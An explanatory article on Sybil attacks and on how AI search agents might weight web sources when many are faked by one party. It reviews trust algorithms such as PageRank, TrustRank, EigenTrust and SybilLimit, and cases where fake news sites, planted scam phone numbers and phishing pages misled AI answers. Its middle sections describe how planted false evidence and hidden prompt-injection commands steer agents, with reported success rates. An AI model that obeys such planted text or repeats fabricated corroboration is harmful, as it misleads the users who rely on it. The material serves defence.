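# How AI agents can weight web sources when many of the sources may be fake

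## The Sybil attack and how AI agents come to rely on web sources

In a Sybil attack, one party operates many identities in a networked system and so gains the influence of many parties. These Sybil identities can be user accounts, computers, reviewers or websites. The name comes from the book *Sybil*, a case study of a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. The attack threatens any system that assumes different identities belong to independent parties, such as an online poll, a product rating or a storage network that keeps copies of a file on several supposedly separate machines.

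AI agents that search the web have the same weakness. A search agent is a language model that issues web searches, reads the results and then answers a question or acts, for instance by buying a product or installing a program. When five websites recommend the same program, the agent has a fair reason to believe them if five separate parties run them, but if one company runs them all, the agent has only that company's word. A fake-source campaign is a set of pages under common control that are made to look independent, and such campaigns already run on the live web. "Source" here means whoever is responsible for a page or feed and its claims, as far as an agent can tell.

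### Why one party can pose as many

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur proved the result that most later work starts from. He distinguished entities, the parties that exist, from identities, the names they appear under. A participant in a network sees only identities. To find out whether two identities belong to different entities, it can rely on an authority that vouches for them, test them itself, or take the word of identities it has already accepted. Douceur studied how well the last two methods work without an authority.

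A useful test must require something that one entity could not do alone. One candidate is a computational puzzle. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of bits, and solving the puzzle means finding an input whose hash ends in a given number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the work of finding such an input, while checking one takes a single step. But an attacker with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve a thousand puzzles in the time allowed and pass as a thousand participants. The tests must also run at the same time for everyone. Otherwise an attacker can solve any number of puzzles one after another, each under a different name.

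Vouching does not prevent the attack either. Suppose a participant accepts every newcomer for whom *q* accepted identities vouch. An attacker who gets *q* identities accepted can have them vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one weak machine can gain multiple identities if the honest participants run their tests at different times. The attacker presents a different identity to each group of *q* honest participants, and each group vouches for it in good faith. The attacker ends up with as many identities as there are groups, which is 100 in a network of 1,000 honest participants where ten vouchers are enough.

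Without an authority, identities stay distinct only if all participants have nearly equal resources, they all validate one another simultaneously, and the number of participants required to vouch for an identity exceeds the number of faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large network.

The result leaves room for partial defenses, such as making false identities harder to create or limiting what they can do. A system may also rely on an authority that is hard to notice. Douceur pointed out that a system that identifies computers by their Internet addresses depends on the bodies that allocate those addresses. The domain name system plays a similar but weak role for websites, since it ensures that each name has one holder but lets a holder register any number of names. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification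 by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. Someone must then check that no applicant already has a certificate, in practice manually or in person, and must find and revoke lost and stolen certificates.

### Corrupted songs and false ratings

File-sharing networks had this problem on a large scale by the early 2000s. Joining was free and anonymous, no central register tied members to real people, most downloads came from strangers, and the record industry stood to profit from sabotaging the networks.

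In *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems*, Liang, Kumar and colleagues measured corrupted music files on KaZaA in 2004, when the network had more than three million active users on a typical day. Firms such as Overpeer, working for record labels, released corrupted copies of new songs in bulk, often with a stretch of white noise in the middle. Among the 500 most common versions of Beyoncé's "Naughty Girl", 73% of the copies were corrupt. Users downloaded these files into their shared folders, and other users then downloaded them from there, so a large number of copies was weak evidence of quality.

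KaZaA let users rate files, but fewer than 2% of the copies had a rating. For two of the seven recent songs in the study, about half of the copies rated good were corrupt. Liang and colleagues concluded that the polluting firms rated their own fakes, because songs with more corrupt copies also had more false good ratings. But careless honest users would produce much the same pattern, because they would rate corrupt copies as good more often when corrupt copies were common. Still, when so few honest users rate files, an attacker needs few false ratings to outnumber theirs.

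*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed rating participants instead of files, because a malicious participant can produce an almost unlimited number of fake files. However, a participant with a bad record can come back under a new name, which is known as whitewashing. Kamvar and colleagues therefore required that newcomers get no advantage from being new. This removes the gain from a new name, but it also makes every honest newcomer start with no reputation.

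*Experience with an Object Reputation System for Peer-to-Peer Filesharing* (Walsh and Sirer, 2006) describes Credence, a system whose users vote on whether a file matches its description. Attackers could distort a plain average by flooding the network with votes, so each user's software weights each vote according to how well the voter's earlier votes agree with the user's own.

### One query through a search agent

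In a web search agent, pages gain and lose influence at several points on the way to an answer, rather than through such explicit votes. The general technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages when a question is asked and a language model answers from them. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form, in which a retriever scores every document in a collection by its similarity to the question and passes the few best to the model, together with the question and some standing instructions. A search agent's collection is the open web, so anyone can add a document to it.

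Suppose a user asks an agent to choose and install a backup program for a small office. In the experimental set-up used in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the agent works in a loop, and at each step it either issues search queries or stops and answers. The search engine returns up to ten ranked results per query, each with a web address, a title, a short summary (snippet) and, where available, the text of the page. A page that does not make the list has no influence, however accurate it is. An attacker who places three pages among the ten supplies almost a third of what the agent sees for that query, and can also prepare for the follow-up queries the agent is likely to issue.

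The agent then reads whatever text it can access. About 30% of the ordinary results that Chen and colleagues collected offered only a snippet, because paywalls and blocks on automated reading prevented access to the full text. An agent may therefore see only two sentences of a careful, paywalled review of backup programs, but the full text of a fake one.

When web pages disagree, the apparent kind of source and the number of pages both affect which answer a model favors. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people and places, attributed the facts to invented sources, and measured how much each source shifted the probability of an answer. Most models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media accounts. But when two social media accounts gave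 the same table of facts and a government agency gave a conflicting one, every model switched to the social media version. Showing a single account's table twice had the same effect.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that their attacks on full search agents succeeded more often as the number of distinct agreeing sources grew, and that repeating the same source did not help. Schuster and colleagues tested older models that had to pick a letter without any reasoning, which may explain the difference. In both experiments, however, an attacker who could add another apparently separate source gained influence.

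In the last step, the agent gives an answer or takes an action. A user who once compared ten links now gets one recommendation, and if the agent installs the program itself, perhaps nobody looks at the sources. The agent can still catch a mistake by searching again before it acts. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) breaks an agent's run into exposure to a false claim, adoption, verification, endorsement and recovery. In tests of ten agents, the agents verified more when their instructions included warnings, but checking rarely led an agent to drop a false claim it had already adopted.

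### Source weight in a small case

Source weight is how much a source's claim counts when an agent forms an answer or chooses an action. In the simplest model, a weighted vote, each source has a numerical weight, and a claim's score is the total weight of the sources that support it divided by the total weight of all the sources.

Let two honest pages recommend backup program A, and let three fake pages, all from one company, recommend program B. With a weight of 1 for every page, B wins by 3 to 2. If the agent knows that one company runs the three fakes, it can make them share a single weight, a third each, and A wins by 2 to 1. The agent may also get the grouping partly wrong:

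| How the agent assigns weight | Total for A (two honest pages) | Total for B (three fakes) | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every page counts 1 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| The three fakes share one weight | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| The agent links only two of the fakes | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| The agent also groups the honest pages by mistake | 1 | 1 | 50% |

With equal weights, the attacker can push A's share as low as it likes. Eight fakes bring it to 20%, and 98 bring it to 2%. With a shared weight, A's share stays at 67% however many fakes the attacker adds. The difficulty is knowing which pages belong together, because Douceur's result implies that strangers cannot reliably supply that information about themselves.

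Common control is only one reason to make pages share a weight. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) notes that genuine publishers who copy the same report are not a Sybil attack merely because they copy it. Their copies may still add nothing to the first report. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) extends the word "Sybil" to any report that adds no information to those already in hand, whoever wrote it, and proves that such reports cannot in general be identified from the reports alone. The useful evidence is corroboration, meaning support from several sources that reached the claim independently.

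A language model does not normally compute such a vote. The weight it gives each source is implicit, and an observer can estimate it only by changing or removing the source and seeing how much the answer changes. An agent's builder can impose explicit weights outside the model, for instance by discarding pages that score below a threshold before the model reads them.

### What carries over from file sharing

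The basic situation is the same. New names are easy to create, the reader knows nothing about most of the parties it meets, and fakes can vouch for one another. Whitewashing is also possible, since the owner of a discredited website can buy another domain. In markets where AI agents deal with each other under registered names, the Sybil attack works almost unchanged. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers many identities and has them praise one another, so that it looks like a popular and well-reviewed trading partner.

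The older defenses are harder to use on ordinary web pages. Pages have no accounts, so an agent must guess who is behind them from domain names, bylines and style. They also cannot be made to solve puzzles, and they carry no explicit votes. Search engines treat a link as an implicit vote for the page it points to, but people link to pages for many reasons. Walsh and Sirer found that even sharing a file was a poor sign of approval, because honest users often shared fakes that had fooled them.

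Feedback is probably the largest difference. Someone who plays a corrupted song hears the noise within minutes and can vote against the file. Walsh and Sirer asked their users to judge only whether a file matched its description, because honest people tend to agree on that. Someone who follows bad advice about a backup program may not discover the problem until a disk fails two years later, and someone who follows bad advice about a supplement may never discover it. Readers seldom report whether a claim on a web page proved true.

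### False evidence and hidden instructions

An attacker's page can mislead an agent in two ways, which Tran and colleagues distinguish by what the planted text is meant to do. False evidence is a statement for the model to treat as true, such as an invented test in which program B came first. A hidden instruction, also called prompt injection, is a command for the model to follow, such as an order to ignore the user's request and recommend B. The subject here is false evidence.

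Chen and colleagues took web pages that looked harmless in a browser and hid either commands to the agent or false facts in parts of the code that human readers don't see. Across 13 models, the attack success rate, meaning the share of test cases in which the system recommended what the attacker wanted, was 0.3% for commands and 2.4% for false facts. It was 24.8% for three openly visible pages that seemed to be independent and agreed with each other, ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 73% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures assume that the attacker's pages already appear in the search results, and more elaborate commands might have succeeded more often.

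The remedies also differ. An agent can ignore every command on a web page and lose little, because the page has no authority over it. But it has to accept some claims from web pages, since it went to the web to collect them.

### Four ways to set the weights

Proposals for deciding how much a source should count fall into four groups:

- **Endorsements from trusted starting points.** Trust spreads along links or recommendations from a few seeds, meaning sources trusted at the outset, so fakes that endorse only one another receive little of it.
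- **Money at risk.** Each participant puts up a stake, money or tokens that it can lose if judged to have acted dishonestly, so a thousand identities need a thousand deposits.
- **Verified identity.** An authority ties each source to a known party, or a proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to one real person who holds no other such account.
- **Past accuracy.** A source earns weight through earlier claims that proved true, so a new fake starts with almost none.

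## Fake-source campaigns aimed at AI systems

Websites that imitate local newspapers were already misleading chatbots in 2024. That July, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading AI models on false stories linked to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the models together repeated the false stories 31.75% of the time. They failed to recognize sites such as the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post" as propaganda fronts. Journalists and security firms have since found fake sources behind AI answers to more ordinary questions, such as how to phone an airline.

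### Local news sites that each promote one candidate

Before the November 2026 US elections, the broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races. It reported on October 30 that 19 of the responses, about half, cited at least one site from a network posing as local news (summarized in Bot Mutiny, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds*, 2026). When NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, because he had the most detailed published plan, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. The site's source code, which software reads but most visitors never see, labeled the stories as news articles.

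The Beacon is one of ten news sites that each promote a single Democrat in a competitive House race. Each of the ten candidates is also the only subject of a second site, which publishes opinion articles urging people to vote for them. An agent that searches for one of these candidates could find a news site and an opinion site that agree. The ten news sites belong to a group of 37 that the digital security firm VisionHeight identified. These sites promote candidates for federal, state and local offices, mostly Democrats, and carry some nonpartisan posts. NPR could not find out who runs the sites, and the organizations it contacted either denied involvement or did not respond.

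The claim about McCann's plan may well be true, so an agent that checked only its accuracy might find nothing wrong. Publishing it in the Beacon is deceptive because readers assume that a local newspaper has looked at all the candidates, and the Beacon wrote about only one.

The 19 responses come from a sample of only about 38, so even if NPR's questions were typical of what voters ask about these races, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

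### False customer-service numbers

Fraudsters have planted false customer-service numbers in ordinary search results for years. Gizmodo, citing a report by the security company Aurascape, described how they had begun targeting AI systems too. Scam numbers had appeared in answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

A much larger investigation followed in September 2026, when the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz published "Dark Sourcery". Attackers had planted posts, PDF files and reviews containing false phone numbers where AI systems would find them. The researchers built a system to detect these attacks, and Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the system had found active attacks against 374 well-known brands, including Delta,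 Lufthansa, Airbnb and Wells Fargo. Customers who call one of the numbers reach a professional-sounding call center that offers to help but charges far more than the official rates.

Thousands of new malicious posts appear every day, many of them on government and university websites. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, explains that scammers place some of them by breaking into the websites of universities, charities, museums and public bodies and publishing PDF files that search engines can find but the sites' administrators do not notice. This matters for any agent that weights sources by web address. If it trusts everything on a university's site, it also trusts the scammer's file, even though the scammer is the source in the sense of being responsible for the claim.

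One of the victims, Marcia Hannon, needed to change a flight for a group of six elderly travelers. The airline's number on their tickets was disconnected, and Hannon was still waiting in its online chat after more than an hour. She then called a number Google displayed. The man who answered sent her an authorization form with the airline's logo. Soon after she signed it, a merchant with no connection to the airline billed her card for $4,500. American Express had flagged the charge as suspicious, although Hannon had approved it.

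Lasker told Globes that people fully trust a phone number when an AI system presents it as fact and several sources confirm it. If one group planted all those sources, they don't corroborate the number. Removing the posts does little good because archived copies stay online and AI systems continue to draw on them.

The researchers reported their findings to the companies concerned. Google replied that its program for rewarding reports of security flaws did not cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Variation alone is a weak reason to close a report. Answers do vary, so a single bad one does not show how often users see them, but asking the same question a few hundred times would give an estimate. Several of the impersonated brands said the problem was not theirs to solve because nobody had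 breached their systems.

### Fake login pages, shops and institutes

The security company Netcraft has tested whether AI systems send people to the right website. Its *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes one case in which a user asked Perplexity for Wells Fargo's login page. Perplexity recommended a copy of the bank's page built with Google Sites, a free tool, and the real site appeared further down.

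Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* describes tests in which the company asked four AI search services nearly 3,000 questions about brands' web pages. Some of the answers linked to working sites that attackers controlled. Earlier research, in 2025, had mostly found a different error, in which models made up web addresses that were unregistered or unused. An unregistered address becomes dangerous only after an attacker notices the error and buys the address, whereas the links Netcraft found could harm a user at once.

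Netcraft also found that the share of malicious links varied between the four services. Attackers publish to the same web, so much of this variation probably comes from how each service selects and filters pages.

TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that Ask Silver, a service that checks websites for scams, has also found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers. Netcraft and Ask Silver agree that AI systems recommend fraudulent sites. This is good evidence that the problem exists but weaker evidence of its size, because both companies benefit when people worry about fraud.

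Attackers also invent institutions, such as the fake think tank in an operation that OpenAI reported in August 2026. Posing as a research institute probably helps them, given the preference for institutional sources that Schuster and colleagues measured.

### How often campaigns succeed

These investigations cannot show how often fake-source campaigns succeed overall, because most of them began with fakes that had already surfaced. Suppose that attackers build 1,000 networks of fake sites and 20 of them get into AI answers. An investigator who traces sources back from the answers will miss the 980 networks that failed, and so will overestimate the success rate. Campaigns that succeed unnoticed also go unreported, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction.

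The published numbers also measure different things. "Dark Sourcery" counted 374 brands targeted by planted material, but that figure does not measure how many people received a false phone number from an AI system or called it. NPR counted citations, and a cited page may have had little effect on the answer or on anyone's vote.

Some campaigns have little success. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted, all of which first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots handled the questions surprisingly well, although NPR advised more caution with the AI summaries in some search engines. The chatbots did better than in NewsGuard's 2024 test, which suggests progress, but the two tests used different questions and models.

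Chatbots resisted the propaganda of three governments in August but cited the Kalamazoo Beacon in October. A likely explanation is that foreign propaganda attracts journalists and fact-checkers, who publish pages that contradict it. Few people outside the campaigns write about a House candidate's plan for affordability, and even fewer would rebut a flattering article about it.

### Size, cost and links between the fakes

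The totals in these cases are large, but the number of fakes behind any one answer can be small. The 37 political sites were spread over many candidates, and each of the ten House candidates had one news site and one opinion site. If 3,000 new posts a day contained false phone numbers and were spread evenly over 374 brands, each brand would get about eight a day. In the Wells Fargo case, a single page was enough. A defense that detects only large numbers of pages making the same claim would therefore miss much of what investigators have found.

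Little is known about what these campaigns cost, but their visible parts look cheap. The Beacon needed a website and 16 articles, which a language model could write in minutes. The fake bank page used free hosting. Planting a file on a university's site takes some hacking skill, but the attacker then gets an established web address for free. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026), a reporter for the news organization ProPublica observes that fakes that took considerable effort a few years ago now take almost none.

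In all these cases, it is unclear whether the fake pages linked to one another. Such links were largely unnecessary, because a search engine can return a page that closely matches the question, and the language model can then use it without any information about whether other sites link to it. Fake pages that don't link to each other also leave less evidence that they belong together.

A campaign leaves other traces because it has to repeat whatever it wants people to believe or do. A scam call center has a limited supply of phone numbers, so the same number may appear under the names of unrelated businesses. Elliott found that the phone numbers listed for a multinational oil storage company also belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and a doctor's office. An agent could look for such conflicts before giving out a number. The check would produce some false alarms,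 since businesses share switchboards and phone companies reassign old numbers.

The political sites have a different weakness. An agent that read the Beacon's whole archive would see that this supposed local paper had covered only one person. But a search agent normally reads only the page that matched its query, and that page looks like any other local news story.

### Topics with few honest pages

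The easiest targets are questions that few honest pages answer. Search researchers call such a gap a data void. The most direct evidence from the live web is an October 2026 paper, covered by Search Engine Journal, in which several AI search tools cited a made-up concept within a week, while other planted topics mostly failed.

Competition probably explains much of the difference. When a concept is new, the planted pages are the only ones that mention it, so any search for it returns them. On an established topic, a planted page has to outrank pages that have collected links and readers for years. Even if it appears in the results, the model also reads pages that contradict it. Some planted pages may have failed for other reasons, for example because a search engine had not yet indexed them or because the model answered from memory without searching.

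A made-up concept is an unrealistic test in one respect, because nobody asks about a term they have never heard. An attacker has to get people to ask about the subject as well as publish pages about it, and advertising can prompt those questions. Someone who sees an ad for an unknown backup program may ask an agent whether it is safe, when every page about the program may come from the company that sells it.

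Famous subjects have data voids too, because the number of relevant sources depends on the exact question. The web has many pages about Lufthansa, but far fewer that give a phone number that a person will answer. Hannon turned to Google only after the airline's own channels had failed. Airlines could therefore make the scam harder by publishing working numbers where customers and search engines can find them.

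Source weights alone cannot protect an agent when every page it finds about a claim is fake. In the weighted vote described earlier, a claim's score is its share of the total weight. Suppose an agent distrusts three fake pages that make the same claim, and gives each a weight of 0.05 instead of 1. If two honest pages with a weight of 1 each contradict the claim, it scores 0.15 out of 2.15, or about 7%. Without the honest pages, it scores 0.15 out of 0.15, or 100%. The agent accepts the claim even though it correctly judged the pages to be poor, because it has nothing to compare them with.

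The agent could prevent this by requiring a total weight of at least 1 before it recommended anything. The three fakes would fall short, and the agent would report that it could not verify the program. Most models do not appear to apply such a rule. In an experiment reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), six of nine models recommended an invented company in 94% to 100% of runs, and only Claude Fable 5 consistently left it out as unverifiable.

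An agent that requires a minimum amount of independent coverage will also reject some legitimate sources and products. A real company in its first month may have no more independent coverage than an invented one. ConsumerAffairs also describes a study of 11,573 AI answers in 15 industries, in which 85% of the recommendations went to brands outside their industry's top five. Smaller companies now get many of their recommendations from AI systems, and those with the least written about them would lose the most under a strict minimum.

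## Weighting sources by endorsements from trusted starting points

Fake sources can easily endorse one another, but they have trouble getting endorsements from honest sources. A company that runs three fake review sites for backup program B can link them together in minutes, but will find it much harder to get a university or a trade magazine to link to them. Yu's *Distributed Computing Column 43* notes that on a social network, someone who creates many identities will similarly struggle to get many honest users to befriend them all.

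Systems that spread trust outward from a few seeds rely on this difference. An attack edge is a link or endorsement from an honest participant to one the attacker controls. In the best designs, the attacker's influence depends on the number of attack edges, so creating more fakes alone doesn't increase it.

### PageRank and link farms

PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. In the notation used here, the score *r*(*p*) of a page *p* is

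*r*(*p*) = *d* × [sum of *r*(*q*)/*L*(*q*) over all pages *q* that link to *p*] + (1 − *d*)/*N*

where *N* is the number of pages, *L*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*, and *d* is a damping factor, usually 0.85. A page with ten links passes a tenth of its score along each, reduced by the damping factor. To compute the scores, software gives every page the same score, applies the formula to all of them, and repeats this until the scores settle, which takes about 20 rounds.

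The formula describes an imaginary visitor who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise restarts at a random page from the whole web. A page's score is the share of time the visitor spends there, so the scores add up to 1.

Because the visitor can restart on any page, every page gets a small score of (1 − *d*)/*N*, even if nothing links to it. A link farm uses these small scores to raise the score of one target page, which all the farm's pages link to. On a web of a million pages, 10,000 farm pages with no incoming links would each have a score of 0.00000015. Together, without links from any honest page, they would raise the target's score to about 0.0013, nearly 1,300 times the average.

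### What a cluster of fakes can gain

Suppose that *k* of the *N* pages are fake and link only to one another. Let *F* be their total score, and let *x* be the score that honest pages pass to them over attack edges, before damping. The cluster's score then has three parts: *dF* circulates inside it, *dx* arrives from honest pages, and (1 − *d*)*k*/*N* comes from restarts. So *F* = *dF* + *dx* + (1 − *d*)*k*/*N*, which gives

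*F* = *k*/*N* + *dx*/(1 − *d*)

If the visitor restarts only at honest seeds, the fakes receive nothing from restarts, and the total is

*F* = *dx*/(1 − *d*)

If *d* is 0.85, *x* is 0.001, and a tenth of all pages are fake, the fakes hold about 10.6% of the total score (0.1 + 0.0057) with restarts everywhere and 0.57% with restarts only at seeds. If the attacker adds pages until half the web is fake and *x* stays the same, the fakes' share rises to 50.6% with restarts everywhere but stays at 0.57% with restarts only at seeds.

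The attacker still gains by linking the fakes together. A visitor who enters the cluster stays for an average of 1/(1 − *d*) steps, or about 6.7, because only a restart leads out. If two fakes link only to each other, one of them can score 0.0031, compared with 0.00085 for a lone fake that links back to honest pages. Adding more fakes cannot raise one fake's score above 0.0031.

Seeds do not limit *x* itself. A link from a page with a score of 0.0002 and ten links contributes 0.00002, so an attacker needs 50 such links to reach an *x* of 0.001. A fake page among the seeds helps the attacker much more than one such link. If a share *s* of the restarts goes to fakes, the fakes' total score grows by *s*, so one fake among 178 equally weighted seeds would gain the attacker about as much as those 50 links.

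A score needs some fixed starting point to fully resist Sybil identities, which are fake identities controlled by one party. A theorem shows that no useful score can do so if it treats all participants alike, but methods based on maximum flow from an agent's own starting point can.

### TrustRank on 31 million sites

TrustRank is PageRank with restarts only at seeds. It relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen tested it on the 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003 (*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, 2004).

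To find useful seeds, Gyöngyi and his colleagues ran PageRank with all the links reversed, which favors sites from which a visitor can reach many others. Many of the top sites were spam, including copies of a popular web directory, so they kept only sites that a major directory listed. Gyöngyi then examined 1,250 sites by hand and accepted 178. Each was run by a clearly identifiable organization, such as a university, a government body or a company, which made the site less likely to deteriorate soon.

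To test TrustRank, the researchers ranked all the sites by PageRank, divided them into 20 groups with equal total scores, and drew 50 sites from each group. Gyöngyi could judge 748 of these 1,000 sites, and he classified 135 of the 748 as spam. Almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the five highest TrustRank groups contained virtually none. Gyöngyi knew what the method was meant to achieve, so independent judges would have made the result more convincing.

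TrustRank was much less useful further down the ranking. If a system had accepted only the top ten groups, 86% of its accepted sites would have been good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and it would have rejected 45% of the good sites. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they scored zero whatever their quality. The Kalamazoo Beacon and a genuine new local newspaper would probably both have scored close to zero at launch.

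Wu, Goel and Davison point out in *Topical TrustRank* that the seeds may cover some topics poorly and that the method favors larger communities. For example, a seed set of universities and government agencies might have few links leading to good reviews of backup software. Wu and colleagues propose dividing the seeds by topic, computing a separate trust score for each topic, and combining the scores.

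### EigenTrust and ratings between participants

EigenTrust makes almost the same calculation with ratings in a file-sharing network. These ratings are better evidence than links because a participant rates only after downloading a file and checking whether it works.

In the design by Kamvar and colleagues, participant *i* counts the good files it has received from participant *j* and subtracts the bad ones, replacing a negative result with zero. It then divides each result by the sum of all its results to get *c*ᵢⱼ, the share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*. The shares add up to 1, so an attacker can't gain influence by handing out enormous ratings. The drawback is that a stranger and a known cheat both get zero.

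The shares form a table *C*, and a list *t* holds everyone's overall trust. The software repeatedly computes

*t* = (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ*t* + *ap*

Here *p* divides the starting trust among the seeds and gives everyone else zero, and *a* is the fraction of trust that returns to the seeds each round. *C*ᵀ is the table with its rows and columns exchanged, so that the formula adds up the trust each participant receives. For participant *j*, the formula multiplies each rater's trust by the share that rater gives to *j*, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by 1 − *a*, and adds *j*'s starting trust, if any. In a simulated network of 1,000 participants, the values settled in fewer than ten rounds.

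In a network of one seed, one other honest participant and two fakes, with *a* = 0.15, suppose the seed gives all its trust to the honest participant, who gives 90% to the seed and, after one good download, 10% to a fake. The fakes rate only each other. Trust settles at about 0.43 for the seed, 0.36 for the honest participant and 0.21 for the fakes combined, and the fakes' total would be the same if there were a thousand of them. They get a fifth of all trust from a tenth of one participant's because trust that enters their cluster circulates there.

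Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks with 63 good participants, three of them seeds. When 40% of all participants were malicious and supported one another, about 87% of downloads were corrupt without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Around half of the remaining corrupt downloads came from honest mistakes, which the simulation set at 5%. Without seeds, the malicious participants could raise their own trust considerably.

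Attackers did better when they earned some real trust. In a network with 20 malicious participants and 53 good ones, the attack worked best when the malicious participants supplied good files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads corrupt. Attackers were more efficient when they divided the work. Some acted as spies, supplying only good files and passing the trust they earned to partners who supplied only corrupt ones. For about 500 good uploads, this produced around 5,000 corrupt downloads, twice as many as when each malicious participant supplied both good and corrupt files.

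Web spammers do something similar with a honey pot, a set of useful pages that attracts links from honest sites and then links to spam. Gyöngyi and colleagues give copies of Unix manuals as an example. Language models have probably made honey pots much easier to build, since they can write useful pages on almost any subject.

EigenTrust is also vulnerable in how it treats newcomers. In simulations, it sent 10% of downloads to participants with zero trust so that new ones could prove themselves. An attacker could fill that group with thousands of disposable identities and crowd out the honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues suggested requiring each newcomer to solve a puzzle that computers could not, such as reading distorted text. A decade later, *SoK*, a survey of Sybil defenses by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, put the cost of defeating such a test at a fraction of a cent.

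### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, describes two methods, SybilGuard and SybilLimit, that use friendships between people to decide which identities to accept, with a proven limit on the number of fakes accepted. Both methods assume that honest participants are well connected, so that a random walk from friend to friend soon has a fair chance of being anywhere in the honest network. In a fast-mixing network of *n* participants, this takes a number of steps proportional to log *n*. A walk this short rarely reaches a fake if there are few attack edges, which are the links between honest participants and fakes.

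In SybilGuard, each participant fixes in advance which outgoing link a route takes after arriving by a given incoming link, so two routes that cross the same link in the same direction merge and stay together. Participants register their identities along their own routes, and one participant accepts another if their routes meet and the registration is valid. All routes from fake participants that cross the same link to an honest participant merge into a single path, which can hold only a limited number of registrations.

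The routes must be long enough for honest participants' routes to meet, on the order of √*n* log *n* steps, and the number of fakes accepted per attack edge grows at the same rate. In a simulated network of a million honest participants, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 fakes per attack edge. Above about 15,000 attack edges, it no longer limited the number of fakes accepted.

SybilLimit uses many short routes instead. Each participant collects the links where its routes end, and two participants accept each other if their collections share a link. The collections can be small. If there are a million links and two participants each pick 1,000 at random, the chance that they have at least one in common is about 63%. With 2,000 each, the chance is about 98%.

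With *g* attack edges, SybilLimit accepts on the order of *g* log *n* fakes. In the simulated network, it accepted about ten per attack edge, so an attacker with 1,000 attack edges could get about 10,000 fakes accepted, even after creating ten million. To outnumber the honest participants, the attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges, compared with 500 under SybilGuard. Yu and colleagues proved that no method based on how fast a network mixes can improve on SybilLimit by more than a factor of order log *n*.

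### Tests on real social networks

These limits hold only if real networks mix quickly and contain few attack edges. Yu and colleagues tested three networks, the largest with nearly a million members, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured mixing more directly in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* and found it much slower. Walks needed roughly 100 to 400 steps to come reasonably close to full mixing on networks from Facebook, YouTube and the computer science bibliography DBLP, and 1,500 to 2,500 steps on the blogging site LiveJournal.

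Part of the difference arises because mixing time is defined by the worst starting point. Walks from most members mixed faster, though they still needed more than the 10 or 15 steps used in the SybilLimit experiments. Yu and colleagues had also removed members with few links before testing. When Alvisi and colleagues did the same to a network of Wikipedia editors, they removed more than 85% of them. A system that did this in practice would treat most of those honest editors as fakes.

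The two assumptions may also conflict. According to *Keep your friends close* (Mohaisen, Hopper and Kim, 2011), networks whose links reflect real acquaintance or intensive interaction, such as co-authorship, mix more slowly than networks whose links mean less. People who know each other form close groups with few links to other groups, so from inside one group, another honest group can look like a cluster of fakes. Easily made links connect the groups better, but an attacker can get them easily too.

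Evidence on whether fakes have few attack edges is mixed. Alvisi and colleagues report that investigators found large clusters of fakes with few attack edges on the social network Tuenti, which is the pattern these defenses rely on. On another network, RenRen, the fakes were isolated from one another and each had many honest friends. When Alvisi and colleagues simulated the RenRen attack on Facebook data, the five defenses they tested ranked a random honest user above a random fake 34% to 49% of the time, which is worse than chance.

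Alvisi and colleagues recommend a more limited goal, in which each honest participant identifies only the trustworthy members of its own community. Their method uses random walks that keep returning to that participant. On Facebook data, it performed about as well as SybilLimit while facing five times as many attack edges. It also failed in the RenRen simulation, where its result was 37%.

Simple checks worked better on RenRen. Flagging users who had fewer than half of their friend requests accepted, and whose friends rarely knew each other, caught over 98% of the fakes and misjudged under 0.5% of honest users. An attacker can avoid the first check by having fakes accept one another's requests. But if honest users accept 10% of requests from fakes, each fake then needs seven links to other fakes for every attack edge. Those links form a dense cluster that random walks can detect, so the two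 defenses work better together than alone.

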